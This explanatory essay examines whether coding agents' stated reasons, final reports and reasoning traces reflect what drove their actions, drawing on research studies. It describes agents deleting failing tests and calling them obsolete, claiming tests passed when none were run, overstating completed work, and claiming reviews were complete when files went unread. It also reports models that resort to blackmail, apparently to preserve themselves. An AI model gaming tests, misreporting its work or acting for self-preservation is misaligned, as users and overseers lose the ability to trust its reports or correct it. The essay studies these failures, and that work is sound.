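# Whether coding agents' stated reasons for their actions can be trusted

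## What does it mean to ask a coding agent why it did something?

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by itself. It reads files, edits code and runs commands until it finishes the job or gives up. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are two examples. The agent also writes a lot about its own actions, including its reasoning before it acts, a report when it finishes, and replies when a user asks why it did something.

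People rely on the reasons coding agents give for their actions. A programmer who reads that an agent removed a function "because nothing calls it" may merge the change without searching for callers. An engineer who finds a database missing will probably start with the agent's explanation. Relying on these reasons makes sense only if they describe what led to the agent's actions, but a language model can write a plausible reason for almost any action.

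### How a coding agent runs

A coding agent has two parts, a model and a harness. The model only takes in text and produces text. The harness is ordinary software that gives the model instructions, carries out the commands the model writes, and records the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two interact in Codex. The harness assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this shell command". If the reply is a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times, until the model ends the turn by writing a message to the user.

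The user writes only a small part of the prompt. Codex's prompt starts with a system message, tool definitions and standing instructions, followed by the permissions in force, any instructions from configuration files, the current working directory, and finally the user's request. The programmer Simon Willison notes in *How coding agents work* that system prompts can run to hundreds of lines, which the user normally never sees. Any of those lines can affect what the agent does.

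Suppose a user asks an agent to get a billing program ready for release and adds that all tests must pass by five o'clock. The agent runs the tests, and one that checks how the program rounds refunds fails. In the test file, the agent finds a comment above the test that reads "old rounding rules, remove after migration", but the comment is out of date and the rules still apply. The agent tries twice to fix the rounding code and fails both times. It then deletes the test and runs the others, which all pass. When it finishes, it tells the user that all tests pass and that it removed one obsolete test. The user asks why it deleted the test, and the agent answers that the test was obsolete.

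The transcript is everything in this run, from the system message to the last reply. The harness also keeps its own record of the tool calls and their results, called the action log. The model does not write that log, so we can use it to check what the model writes.

An agent's actions depend partly on chance. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Each draw affects the next, so from the same transcript an agent might delete the test in one run and make a third attempt at the rounding code in another. Users often cannot turn this randomness off. According to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, the company's newest models reject any request that changes the randomness settings from their defaults.

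### Three kinds of stated reason

A model's reasoning trace, also called its chain of thought, is the text it writes before it acts or answers. In current agents, a trace can appear before every tool call. When the model writes it, the input includes everything up to that point, such as the request, the files the agent has opened and the failures so far, but not the result of the action it is about to take. In the invented case, the relevant trace is whatever the model wrote between the second failed repair and the deletion. Because later tokens depend on earlier ones, this text could have influenced the deletion, but it would take an experiment to find out whether it did.

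The final report is the message that closes the turn. By then the input also contains the results of all the actions, unless the harness has cut some of them. The report is written for a reader, and it comes too late to influence the actions it describes. It usually mixes claims about what happened, such as "all tests pass", with justifications, such as calling something "obsolete". The user can check the first kind against the action log, but the log does not settle whether a justification influenced what the agent did.

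An after-the-fact answer comes in a new turn, when the user asks for it. The agent's input now includes the question, and its wording can influence the answer. "Why did you delete a test we still needed?", unlike "Why did you delete that test?", implies that the deletion was a mistake.

Some text falls between these kinds. Just before a tool call, several recent Claude models can write a short progress update on what they found and what they will do next. Like reasoning, the update comes before the action, but it is written for the person watching.

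In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) planted hints in multiple-choice questions for 12 openly available reasoning models and checked whether the models acknowledged them. A keyword search found acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only about 28.6% of the answer text. Keyword searches are crude, and exam questions are very different from coding work. Still, the gap is a good reason to assess reasoning and answer text separately, because a single figure for the reliability of "stated reasons" would be close to meaningless.

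The reasoning trace a user reads is often not the text the model wrote. Anthropic never returns the raw reasoning. It provides a summary written by a different model, and on its newer models it does so only if the developer asks. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning and provides a summary on request. If the summary in the invented case does not mention the five o'clock deadline, the reader cannot tell whether the model never wrote about it or the summariser dropped it. Asking the agent to print its reasoning in the reply may not help either, because Anthropic warns that such a request might be refused on several recent Claude models.

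Between tool calls, the harness sends the model's full reasoning back to the vendor's server in encrypted form, and the server decrypts it for the model. An agent can therefore use reasoning that its user has never been able to read.

### What happens when a user types "why did you do that?"

The harness adds the question to the conversation and sends it all to the model. As Willison explains, language models are stateless, meaning they retain nothing between requests, so the software resends the whole exchange each time to make the conversation appear continuous. The model therefore works from the transcript, in which the deletion is now a past event, rather than from a stored memory of the decision. It generates its answer token by token, with the same element of chance, so asking again from the same point may produce a different reason.

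Providers often save the numbers that the model computed for earlier text, because reusing them takes less computation. But the same model would compute the same numbers again from the same text, so the saved copy holds no extra record of the decision.

If the transcript is complete, the agent may still give a good answer, because it can draw on the comment, the deadline, the failed repairs and the reasoning. An engineer reading the same text could also make a decent guess. But the transcript may well be incomplete by the time the user asks.

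Reasoning is often the first part of an agent's context to be removed. Anthropic's servers keep reasoning from earlier turns for Opus 4.5 and later and Sonnet 4.6 and later, but remove it for older versions. By default, OpenAI keeps it for the GPT-5.6 models and removes it for models released earlier. A "why" question starts a new turn, so on the older models the reasoning behind the deletion is removed when the user asks about it.

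Changing models can also drop the earlier reasoning. This happens when a conversation moves from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5, or between OpenAI's model families. The model that explains the deletion is then not the one that chose it, though the conversation still reads as if a single agent wrote it all.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes how Claude's reasoning was accidentally erased in some sessions. On March 26 the company shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug caused the change to clear reasoning again on every later turn, and if the user sent a message while the agent was in the middle of its work, the current turn's reasoning was cleared too. Anthropic wrote that Claude kept working "increasingly without memory of why it had chosen to do what it was doing".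 Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. It did not study what the agent said in those sessions when users asked for its reasons, but the agent would have had to give any such answer without most of the reasoning it was asked about.

A long run can exceed the amount of text a model can take in at once, so some agents use compaction, which replaces the conversation with a shorter stand-in. Bolin explains that Codex does this once the conversation passes a set length. In an early version, the model wrote a summary. The current version returns a list of items, one of them encrypted and unreadable to the user. Anthropic's *Context windows* says that its compaction also summarises the earlier parts of a conversation. In the invented case, a summary might shrink the whole episode to "removed obsolete rounding test; all tests pass". If asked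 about it a day later, the agent would have its own earlier justification in its input and nothing there to check it against.

Developers can also have old tool results cleared to save space. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes an option that removes the oldest results first and leaves a placeholder for each. The removed results could include the error message from the failing test or the file with the misleading comment. The agent may also use the remaining text less reliably, because accuracy and recall decline as the input grows, an effect Anthropic calls context rot.

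Even a perfect transcript contains only the tokens that the software sampled, not the probabilities of the alternatives. If the agent was about equally likely to delete the test or repair the code, the transcript wouldn't show that the choice was close. Part of the true answer to "why did you delete it?" would then be that random sampling happened to select deletion.

### What would make the answer right

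To judge an agent's answer, one needs an account of what a correct answer would be. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, put the question for agents as "why this action now", given the alternatives open to the agent and what it had in front of it. That suggests a definition of cause by comparison. Something in the transcript was a cause of an action if, without it and with everything else unchanged, the action would have been less likely. Write *T* for the transcript up to the action *A*, and *T*∖*X* for the same transcript with *X* taken out. Then the influence of *X* on *A* is

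P(*A* | *T*) − P(*A* | *T*∖*X*)

and *X* counts as a cause to the extent that this difference is above zero. The definition uses probabilities because the same transcript can lead to different actions. It is also something one can measure, by running the model many times with and without *X*.

Developers already reason this way. In April 2026, Anthropic investigated a drop in coding quality by removing lines from Claude Code's system prompt to see what each one did. One line instructed the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 unless the task needed more. Anthropic found that the line caused a 3% drop for two models in one evaluation, and withdrew it. It reported that the line reduced quality "in combination with other prompt changes". How much one factor matters typically depends on what else is in the prompt. Two factors can also make each other's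 effects hard to detect. If the deadline and the comment were each enough to make the agent delete the test, removing only one would change nothing, but it would be odd to conclude that neither mattered.

The standard vocabulary for judging explanations comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the model's output. A coding agent's stated reason is therefore faithful if it matches what influenced the action. An explanation can have one property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with none. They also argue that people cannot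 assess faithfulness by reading an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. A reader's approval therefore measures only plausibility. "The test was obsolete" is a plausible reason, especially if a comment in the file supports it.

They add that faithfulness should be a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies, so a strict enough critic can always find a case where it departs from the model's actual processing. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that some information must be lost when a computation spread across a great many numbers is reduced to a few sentences. They therefore distinguish incomplete explanations from unfaithful ones. If the comment and the deadline both raised the chance of deletion and the agent mentions only the comment, its answer is incomplete. If the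 comment made no difference, the answer is false as an account of the cause. This distinction is fair to the model, but it may not help the user, because the omitted factor can be the one worth knowing about. A team that learns only about the misleading comment will fix it and keep writing deadlines into its prompts.

A rationalisation is a justification for a conclusion or action that something else produced. It can come before the action, as when a model is already almost certain to delete the test but writes a paragraph of reasons first. It can also be true of the code. If the test really had been obsolete, the agent's sentence would have been correct but could still have played no part in the deletion. A user who checks whether the test was obsolete learns whether the deletion was acceptable, but not why it happened or whether the agent will do the same to a test that matters.

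The deleted test has several possible causes, and the agent's reply is the same in every row.

| What led to the deletion | Where it sits | What "the test was obsolete" then amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| The misleading comment | The test file, which the agent opened | A faithful reason, although the test was not obsolete |
| The comment and the deadline together | The test file and the user's request | An incomplete reason |
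| The deadline alone | The user's request | A rationalisation |
| Two failed repairs, after which deletion was the easy way out | Earlier tool results | A rationalisation |
| A habit from training of removing whatever stops the tests from passing | The model's weights, the numbers that training set | A rationalisation |

The habit from training is harder to detect than the other possible causes. It could form if training rewarded the model for passing tests and seldom penalised it for how it passed them. Editing the transcript can't remove the habit, so revealing it requires a comparison with a model trained differently. The transcript also contains no record of that training, so an agent that answers from the transcript can choose only among the comment, the deadline and the failed repairs.

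## Do coding agents' reports match what they did?

An agent's actions are easier to check than its reasons, because anyone with the action log can compare it with the agent's report. If the report is wrong about the actions, readers have little basis for trusting the agent's stated reasons.

### How much of the work a report mentions

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' reports with logs from 5,851 real sessions containing 355,942 tool calls. The sessions come from *SWE-chat*, a public dataset of open-source developers' work with coding agents, and 82.9% of them used Claude Code. The researchers treated the agent's last message in each session as its report and used a language model to split it into separate claims. They matched each claim to at most one tool call. If a claim named a file or command, a simple rule matched it to the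 first call containing that name. A second model step handled most of the other claims.

Their main measure is omission, the share of logged actions that no claim refers to:

omission = 1 − (logged actions that some claim refers to) / (all logged actions)

Suppose the agent in the billing case made ten tool calls. It listed the files, ran the tests, opened the test file and the rounding code, edited the code, ran the tests, edited the code again, ran the tests again, deleted the failing test and ran the remaining tests. It then reported that all tests pass and that it removed one obsolete test. These two claims match the last test run and the deletion, so omission is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. The eight actions left out of the report include both failed repairs.

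In the real sessions, mean omission was 0.906, so the average report mentioned 9.4% of the agent's actions. Much of this omission comes from how short the reports were relative to the sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. Each claim can match only one action, so a sentence such as "I updated all twelve callers" would count as one edit. A four-claim report on a 59-action session can therefore cover at most 6.8% of the actions, even if its claims are honest and well chosen.

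Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also measured recoverability, meaning how much of the log a reader could reconstruct from the report. They gave a model only the report and asked it to list the actions the report implied, sorted into six types such as reading, writing and executing. They scored the list with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the list that is correct with the share of the log that the list covers. In the billing case, a reader could correctly infer one write and one execution, but those are only two of ten actions, so F1 is 0.33. The real reports averaged 0.20. Length limits this score too, since a reader who correctly listed four of 59 actions would get only 0.13.

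Omissions in a report were also only a weak sign that the developer would later change or remove lines the agent had written. The omission rate was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where this happened than in those where it didn't.

### Reports that resemble the plan

Agents often state a plan before they start, and the plan stays in the transcript while the agent writes its report. A report could therefore describe the planned work instead of the work the agent did. To test for this, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich turned the plan, the log and the report into sequences of the six action types. They then calculated

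drift = (share of the report's sequence found in the plan) − (share found in the log)

where "found" means that the actions appear in the same order, though others may come between them. Say an agent plans to edit a file and run the tests, makes the edit, skips the tests, and reports both. The plan contains the whole of the report's sequence and the log contains half of it, so drift is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A positive score means that the report is closer to the plan, and a negative score means that it is closer to the log.

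Across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, median drift was exactly zero, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. But drift rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a rank correlation of 0.55. (A rank correlation is 1 when two quantities always rise together and 0 when they are unrelated.) Agents often departed from their plans, leaving an average of 27.7% of planned steps undone. In the sessions where they departed furthest, the typical report resembled the plan more than the log.

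Part of this correlation follows from the definitions. If an agent carries out its whole plan in order, the log contains the plan, so anything the report shares with the plan it also shares with the log. Drift can therefore be positive only if the agent leaves out or reorders a step, which pushes both measures up. But the definitions do not require reports to match the plan more closely than the log when the two differ, and in the sessions with the largest departures, reports usually did. The measure also ignores which file or command an action involved. The correlation is reasonable evidence that an agent's earlier statements of intent can end up in its account of what happened, but the 0.55 probably overstates the strength of this effect.

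### How often reports are false

One agent in the study reported "All tests pass" without having run any tests. The twelve actions in its log were all either file reads or text searches (grep) of the test files. Another agent reported pushing its changes to the remote repository, though its log contained no push. A third reported creating a pull request, a proposal to merge code, when it had only inspected an existing test run and some configuration files.

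Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could not determine how often agents make such claims. They had a model decide whether each claim had support in the log, and a human coder then judged 99 of the claims without seeing the model's verdicts. The model found support for 66 of them and the coder for only 36. They agreed on 55, but two judges approving claims at those rates would agree on about 45 by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, divides the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible. Here it is (55 − 45) / (99 − 45), or about 0.185, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

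With agreement that low, the model's verdicts can't give a reliable rate of false claims. The model marked 35.3% of all claims as unsupported. The true figure is probably higher by an unknown amount, because in 37 of the 44 disagreements the model credited the agent and the human coder did not. The human coder's count can't replace the model's, because the 99 claims were not a random sample. The researchers drew them evenly across the model's verdicts and only from claims that the simple rules had failed to match. The omission figure is still usable, since lenient verdicts can only make reports look more complete than they are.

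In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) learned more from the same dataset by having people check the reports. One researcher compared 435 reports with records of the agents' work, and a second verified the results. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and three or more in 57. They call such claims "unfaithful", meaning that the records don't support them, which is different from a reason that misstates the cause of an action. They excluded claims that the surviving records couldn't settle, so the count may miss some problems.

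Invented actions seem to be a small part of the problem. Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. In 69.3% the agent had overstated what its work achieved, while only 3.8% misreported whether or when an action took place or what it changed. One agent merged some code, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user cared about had not changed. Another reported that a fix was live and healthy in production, but the health check it relied on had tested the previous version. The sample includes only errors that users noticed, which may distort the proportions. Even so, checking only that the reported actions took place would miss most of the errors in this sample.

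Serious cases are much rarer than 37%. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study from the research group Transluce, found severe overselling in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. It counted a misleading claim as severe if it was flagrant or had significant consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into production. Most false claims in reports meet neither condition. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of the problems developers had with agents, although the overall rate of problems fell.

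Small, well-defined tasks produce fewer false reports. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 combinations of model and harness in small repositories, each offering a shortcut that looked like a finished job. Most combinations had no runs in which the agent took the shortcut and reported the job as done, and the worst had two out of 12. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) found that Claude Code and Codex ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps examined. It still confirmed 13 claims of completion that its hidden tests contradicted, which suggests that agents usually take the actions they report but overstate what those actions show.

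Agents' claims of success were less reliable than their admissions of failure in *AgentSWE* (2026), which had coding agents build and improve other agents and compared their reports with the record of what they did. The record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. In several of those nine, the agent vouched for code it had never run in its final form. For instance, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. A user with little time should therefore check claims of success first.

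### What a reader can learn from a report

Counting actions gives opening a file the same weight as discovering a security hole. A better test measures what a reader knows after reading the report. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a test, CTXGAP. It uses 37 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems from Python projects with hidden tests that show whether a fix works. In four stages, the agent had to investigate the problem, write a fix, test it and report the result, and assess the remaining risks. The researchers stopped after each stage. A model extracted facts about the state of the task, such as failures, decisions, progress and risks, from the full record and turned them into 4,799 usable questions.

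A model then answered the same questions given different amounts of the record. Separately, the researchers copied the agent's session at each stage and asked the copy the same questions, without access to tools.

| What the answering model had | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| The latest report only | 23.9% |
| All the agent's reports so far | 52.0% |
| Everything displayed in the terminal | 73.6% |
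| The full record without the agent's reasoning | 89.0% |
| The full record | 92.7% |
| The agent's own session, questioned directly | 93.6% |

The agents could answer nearly all the questions, so they had the missing facts when they wrote their reports. Users can get most of these facts by asking directly, but they have to know what to ask, and they are unlikely to ask about a failed attempt they have never heard of.

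An outside reader with the full record answered 92.7% of factual questions about the agent's work correctly, compared with 93.6% for the agent itself. A user with a complete record therefore does not need to rely on the agent to find out what happened. Even without the agent's reasoning, which vendors often withhold, the reader got 89.0% right. These results do not settle whether a model has privileged access to the causes of its behaviour, because all the answers were in the record.

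One weakness of this measurement is that a single model, HY4-preview, extracted the facts, wrote and answered the questions, and did much of the grading. Xu and colleagues repeated it with a DeepSeek model in all those roles and found a gap of 39.8 points between the full record and the reports, close to the original 40.7, so the gap is unlikely to be specific to one model. Another weakness is that questions drawn from an execution record will tend to favour details that no sensible report would include, so the gap doesn't show that users needed the missing facts.

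Explanations of the finished code can be tested in a similar way. Pan, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *ExplainBench*, start from the idea that an informative explanation should enable a reader to answer questions correctly. They give a language model the agent's explanation of its code change and score the explanation by how well the model answers questions about how the faulty code was supposed to behave and what happens after the change. For the billing program, one question might ask how a particular refund should be rounded, and another what the changed program does with it. If the rounding is still wrong, a fluent explanation that says it now works would lead the model to a wrong answer.

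ExplainBench ranks agents differently from SWE-bench Verified, which scores only whether their fixes work, so the agents that are better at fixing code are not always better at explaining their fixes. The most important recurring fault in the explanations was that agents often described incorrect changes as correct, much as the agents studied by Yang and colleagues overstated their success. Pan and colleagues also built an auditing agent that runs extra tests and revises the explanation based on the results. It improved the explanations of every agent they evaluated, so the original agents could have avoided at least some of their errors by making more checks themselves.

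### Which omissions matter

A summary is supposed to leave things out. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich accept this, noting that a report that listed every action would be as long as the log. A developer doesn't need to hear about each of the 30 files an agent opened while looking for a function, and a report that omitted almost nothing would be no use to them. The 9.4% figure alone is therefore a weak criticism of the reports.

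The reply is weaker against CTXGAP. Xu and colleagues had two models independently judge whether each question in a sample concerned something a supervisor would need to decide what to do next or to assess progress or risk. On the 125 questions that both models judged relevant, readers of the reports got 55.3% right and readers of the full record got 91.4% right. That gap was nearly as large as the one across all the questions. No human supervisor checked the models' judgments of relevance. The reports' length doesn't fully explain the gap either, because readers' scores rose by about eight points when a model with access to the full record rewrote the reports at about the same total length.

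In one of the study's Django tasks (Django is a framework for building websites), the agent worked out that on sites with certain custom user accounts, its change could crash the server when someone changed their password and then visited from another device. Previously, the site would have logged them out. The reports omitted this condition. In a task on the testing tool pytest, a command temporarily undid the agent's changes and then failed before any tests ran. The agent restored its work and ran the test successfully, and the reports included only the later result. The Django omission could lead a developer to ship a fault. The pytest omission is fairly harmless because the agent recovered, although it would matter to someone investigating why the files had briefly changed.

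A brief mention in a report is often not enough for readers to work out what the agent did. Two people examined a sample of the facts that readers had failed to recover from the reports. One attributed 55.4% of the gap, and the other 59.2%, to facts that the reports mentioned in too little detail to answer the question. For example, one report mentioned that the agent had tested with a fake version of a database program, but did not identify the two scripts involved or explain what each one tested. When the researchers added another brief mention to such reports, readers did no better.

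Omissions do the most harm when they concern how thoroughly the agent checked its work, because the user then skips a check that nobody has made. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents running on 12 models to review sets of files small enough for the model to read in full, and to describe the scope of their review. They counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached the agent. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed that its review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not disclose the gap.

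The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew that someone still had to look at the rest. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to be demanding, so these rates should not be applied to everyday work. The comparison does show why it is useful for a report to name the files the agent did not read, and usually unnecessary to list the ones it did.

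By this standard, the report in the billing case didn't need to include the file listing, but it should have mentioned the two failed repairs. The user would then have known that the rounding code was probably still broken, and that the agent deleted the test only after failing to make it pass.

### A correct description can come with a wrong explanation

If the report mentioned the failed repairs, it would describe the run better and give the user a reason to doubt the word "obsolete". The user still would not know why the agent deleted the test.

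Agents overstate what they know even when they explain the software they work on. Among the withdrawn claims that Yang and colleagues classified, 25 presented a cause as established when the evidence did not support it. One agent was investigating why an application played no sound. An earlier assessment had suggested that one audio component might not be receiving any data, but the final report stated as fact that the component produced a silent stream. The agent replaced the playback code and the new version compiled, but the agent had never tested that component separately.

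A report can get every file, command and test result right and still give the wrong reason for deleting the billing test. Finding the actual reason takes an experiment on the agent, like the one an engineer could run on the software by swapping the component and listening for a change.

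## Does the reasoning written before an action drive the action?

An agent writes its reasoning trace before it acts, so the trace, unlike the final report, can be one of the action's causes. An engineer who reads the trace may therefore see part of the process that led the agent to delete the test, but not if the agent would have deleted it whatever the trace contained.

### How a trace can affect an action

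A model can do only a limited amount of computation per token, so writing out intermediate steps lets it solve problems it could not solve otherwise. These steps also serve as memory, because later steps can use earlier results.

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, measured how much reasoning before acting matters to an agent that handles files. The agent had to archive the unlocked log files in a small file system without touching any locked file. It received occasional notices that a file's lock had switched, but not the lock's new state, so it had to work out from the history which files were locked. The researchers tested two small Qwen models with reasoning on and off. Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule, compared with at most 2.3% with reasoning. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rates were 15.2% without reasoning and at most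 4.8% with it.

Most of the benefit came from reasoning written just before the action. When Mouseli and Moayedi deleted each turn's reasoning before the next turn, the agents still rarely broke the rule, although Qwen3-8B did better in runs twice as long when it kept its old reasoning. Old notes could also mislead the agents. In some runs, a note correctly recorded that a file was unlocked, and then the lock switched. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 31 of 75 such cases, compared with 10 when the researchers had removed its notes. A coding agent that noted early in a run that a test was obsolete might likewise act on that note after the facts had changed.

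### When the decision comes before the reasoning ends

A reasoning trace can also have no effect on the action. If the request and the files already make one action almost certain, the model will probably take that action regardless of what it writes first.

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied when an agent settles on a decision. Their agent, running on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, moved through a grid to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose a move immediately. In the median case, its preferred move stopped changing 49% of the way through the reasoning. When the agent stated a choice explicitly in its reasoning, its preference had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens.

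In the first half of the trace, the agent's preferred move changed six times on average before it settled. Even then, the choice could still change: when Okcu and colleagues gave the agent reasoning from a different decision, its move tended to follow that reasoning. The second half of a trace may therefore make no difference in an ordinary run but still change the agent's move if someone alters it.

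### Four ways to interfere with a trace

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran the standard experiments, reported in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They point out that reasoning written before an answer does not necessarily cause the answer. To test whether it did, they altered a model's reasoning in four ways on eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

| Change to the reasoning | What the result would show | What happened |
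|---|---|---|
| Cut it short and ask for the answer | If the answer stays the same, the missing part probably came after the answer had settled | The full reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets, and more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems |
| Insert a mistake and let the model continue | If the answer changes, the model is probably not ignoring its reasoning | The question sets ranked almost the same as in the first test |
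| Paraphrase the beginning and let the model continue | If accuracy falls, the exact wording may carry information that readers cannot see | Accuracy hardly changed |
| Replace it with rows of dots | If accuracy rises, the model benefits from extra computation that it does not write down | Accuracy did not rise |

The differences between question sets suggest that a model relies on its reasoning when a question is hard to answer without it. Science questions for schoolchildren were easy enough to answer directly, while the algebra problems took several steps. Larger models depended less on reasoning. On seven of the eight sets, it changed the answers of a model with 13 billion weights more often than those of one with 175 billion. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) similarly found that answers stayed the same with and without reasoning mostly when the model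 already strongly favoured one.

In a single run, a coding agent may make some decisions that depend on written reasoning and others that don't. Correcting the rounding code in the billing program takes several steps of calculation, which the agent probably can't do without writing them down. Deciding to delete a test that keeps failing takes hardly any calculation. The trace could therefore be essential to the repair attempts but have no effect on the deletion, which is the action the user wants explained.

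The 2023 results do not apply directly to current agents. Lanham and colleagues asked a chat model to think step by step, and it wrote about four sentences per question. Developers now train models to reason at length, and these models respond differently when their reasoning is altered.

### Models often correct a planted mistake

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, repeated this kind of test on nine reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. They made seven kinds of change, including wrong steps, invented facts, random characters and passages from Wikipedia, at five points in each trace. The models then continued, and in most cases they still reached the right answer nearly every time. The experiment used only problems that all nine models had originally solved, so it probably overstates how well they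 would recover on harder ones.

The models' next sentences often showed how they recovered. One model, given a false rule about multiplying by nine, wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the problem. Normally, about 15% of the sentences in a trace expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning. That share rose sharply after most of the changes and returned to normal within about five sentences. Adding the word "Wait" after a change made recovery more likely, so a single word in the trace can affect the final answer. The effect was especially strong when the researchers had inserted the start of an unrelated piece of reasoning early in the trace. In that case, adding "Wait" raised the share of problems that models usually got right by about 20 percentage points.

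Paraphrasing gave a different result than it did in 2023. It removed many of the expressions of doubt, the models kept writing in the more confident style, and their accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change. When a reasoning model's accuracy falls after paraphrasing, the cause may therefore be that the model stopped checking its work, and not that the original wording held hidden information.

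These findings matter for Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, who tested the reasoning of a question-answering agent based on GPT-4o. A critic model rewrote the first step of the agent's reasoning so that it contradicted the original, and the agent continued from there. Khanzadeh scored how much the answer changed:

sensitivity = 1 − *S*(*a*, *a*\*)

Khanzadeh rewrote steps in an agent's reasoning and had another model rate how similar the new answer was in meaning to the original, from 0 to 1. If the answers were nearly the same despite a substantial rewrite, Khanzadeh counted a violation. The violation rate was 96% for science questions, 92% for general knowledge and 20% for mathematics. In one case, a step was rewritten to deny that humans cause global warming, and the agent still gave essentially its original answer. Khanzadeh calls such traces "Reasoning Theater" and concludes that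 the agent's answers came from what it had learned in training.

That conclusion is too strong, because the agent wrote all the later steps afresh and so could correct the false one. Khanzadeh reports that it often did, and takes this as further evidence that the reasoning is inessential. But if an agent rejects a false premise in writing and then answers correctly, the written rejection may have caused the correct answer. The agent also knew the facts about global warming from training, so it didn't need any particular sentence to answer correctly. As with the comment and the deadline in the billing case, one sufficient cause can hide the effect of another.

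Project Ariadne shows that the answers to factual questions seldom depended on the first reasoning step. Answers that didn't depend on that step were much less common in mathematics, which agrees with the finding that models rely on their reasoning when they need it. The exact percentages deserve little weight because the paper gives its sample as 500 questions in one place and 30 traces in another.

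Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, developed a test that accounts for such corrections. To remove a sentence from a trace, they had the model write new continuations from that point and kept those that said something else. If the idea came back later, they removed it again, until they had traces without it. They then compared what the model did with and without the idea. They found that sentences written by hand or copied from elsewhere had little effect on the model's decisions, while replacements the model wrote at that point had much larger effects. Experiments that insert outside text can therefore understate how much a model's own reasoning matters.

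Macar and colleagues applied the test to a scenario in which models threaten to reveal a man's affair, apparently to protect themselves. In some traces, the models gave self-preservation as a reason, with sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". These sentences were easy to remove, and removing them barely changed how often the models resorted to blackmail. Removing sentences that set out the plan had a larger effect. The researchers therefore suggest that the statements about survival were closer to rationalisations than to causes. However, the test removed only the sentences. The models' instructions still contained the facts that might prompt a concern for survival, so that concern could have affected the decision without the models writing it down.

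### Good arguments for contradictory answers

A model can also rationalise when nobody has altered its reasoning or planted anything in its prompt. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models 4,834 pairs of ordinary questions in which one answer had to be yes and the other no. In one pair, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. For the first question, the model reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and correctly answered no. For the second, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and wrongly answered no. It answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts and to the second in 126 of 200.

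A reader who saw only one of the arguments would have no reason to suspect a problem. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of reversed questions only if the model was much less accurate on one than on the other, and if the error matched a general lean towards yes or no on that type of question. GPT-4o-mini met both conditions on 13.49% of the pairs, DeepSeek R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning on 0.04%. These models are now old, but the low rates for the two reasoning models are encouraging. However, the test only detects biases that reversing a question exposes, so 0.04% is not an estimate of how often Claude 3.7 Sonnet rationalises in general.

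The researchers found signs of the bias in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, before any reasoning began. This favours rationalisation, but they do not claim to have proved that the answer came first. Recall could also contribute, since reversing a question might change which facts the model recalls, and those facts might then lead to a different answer.

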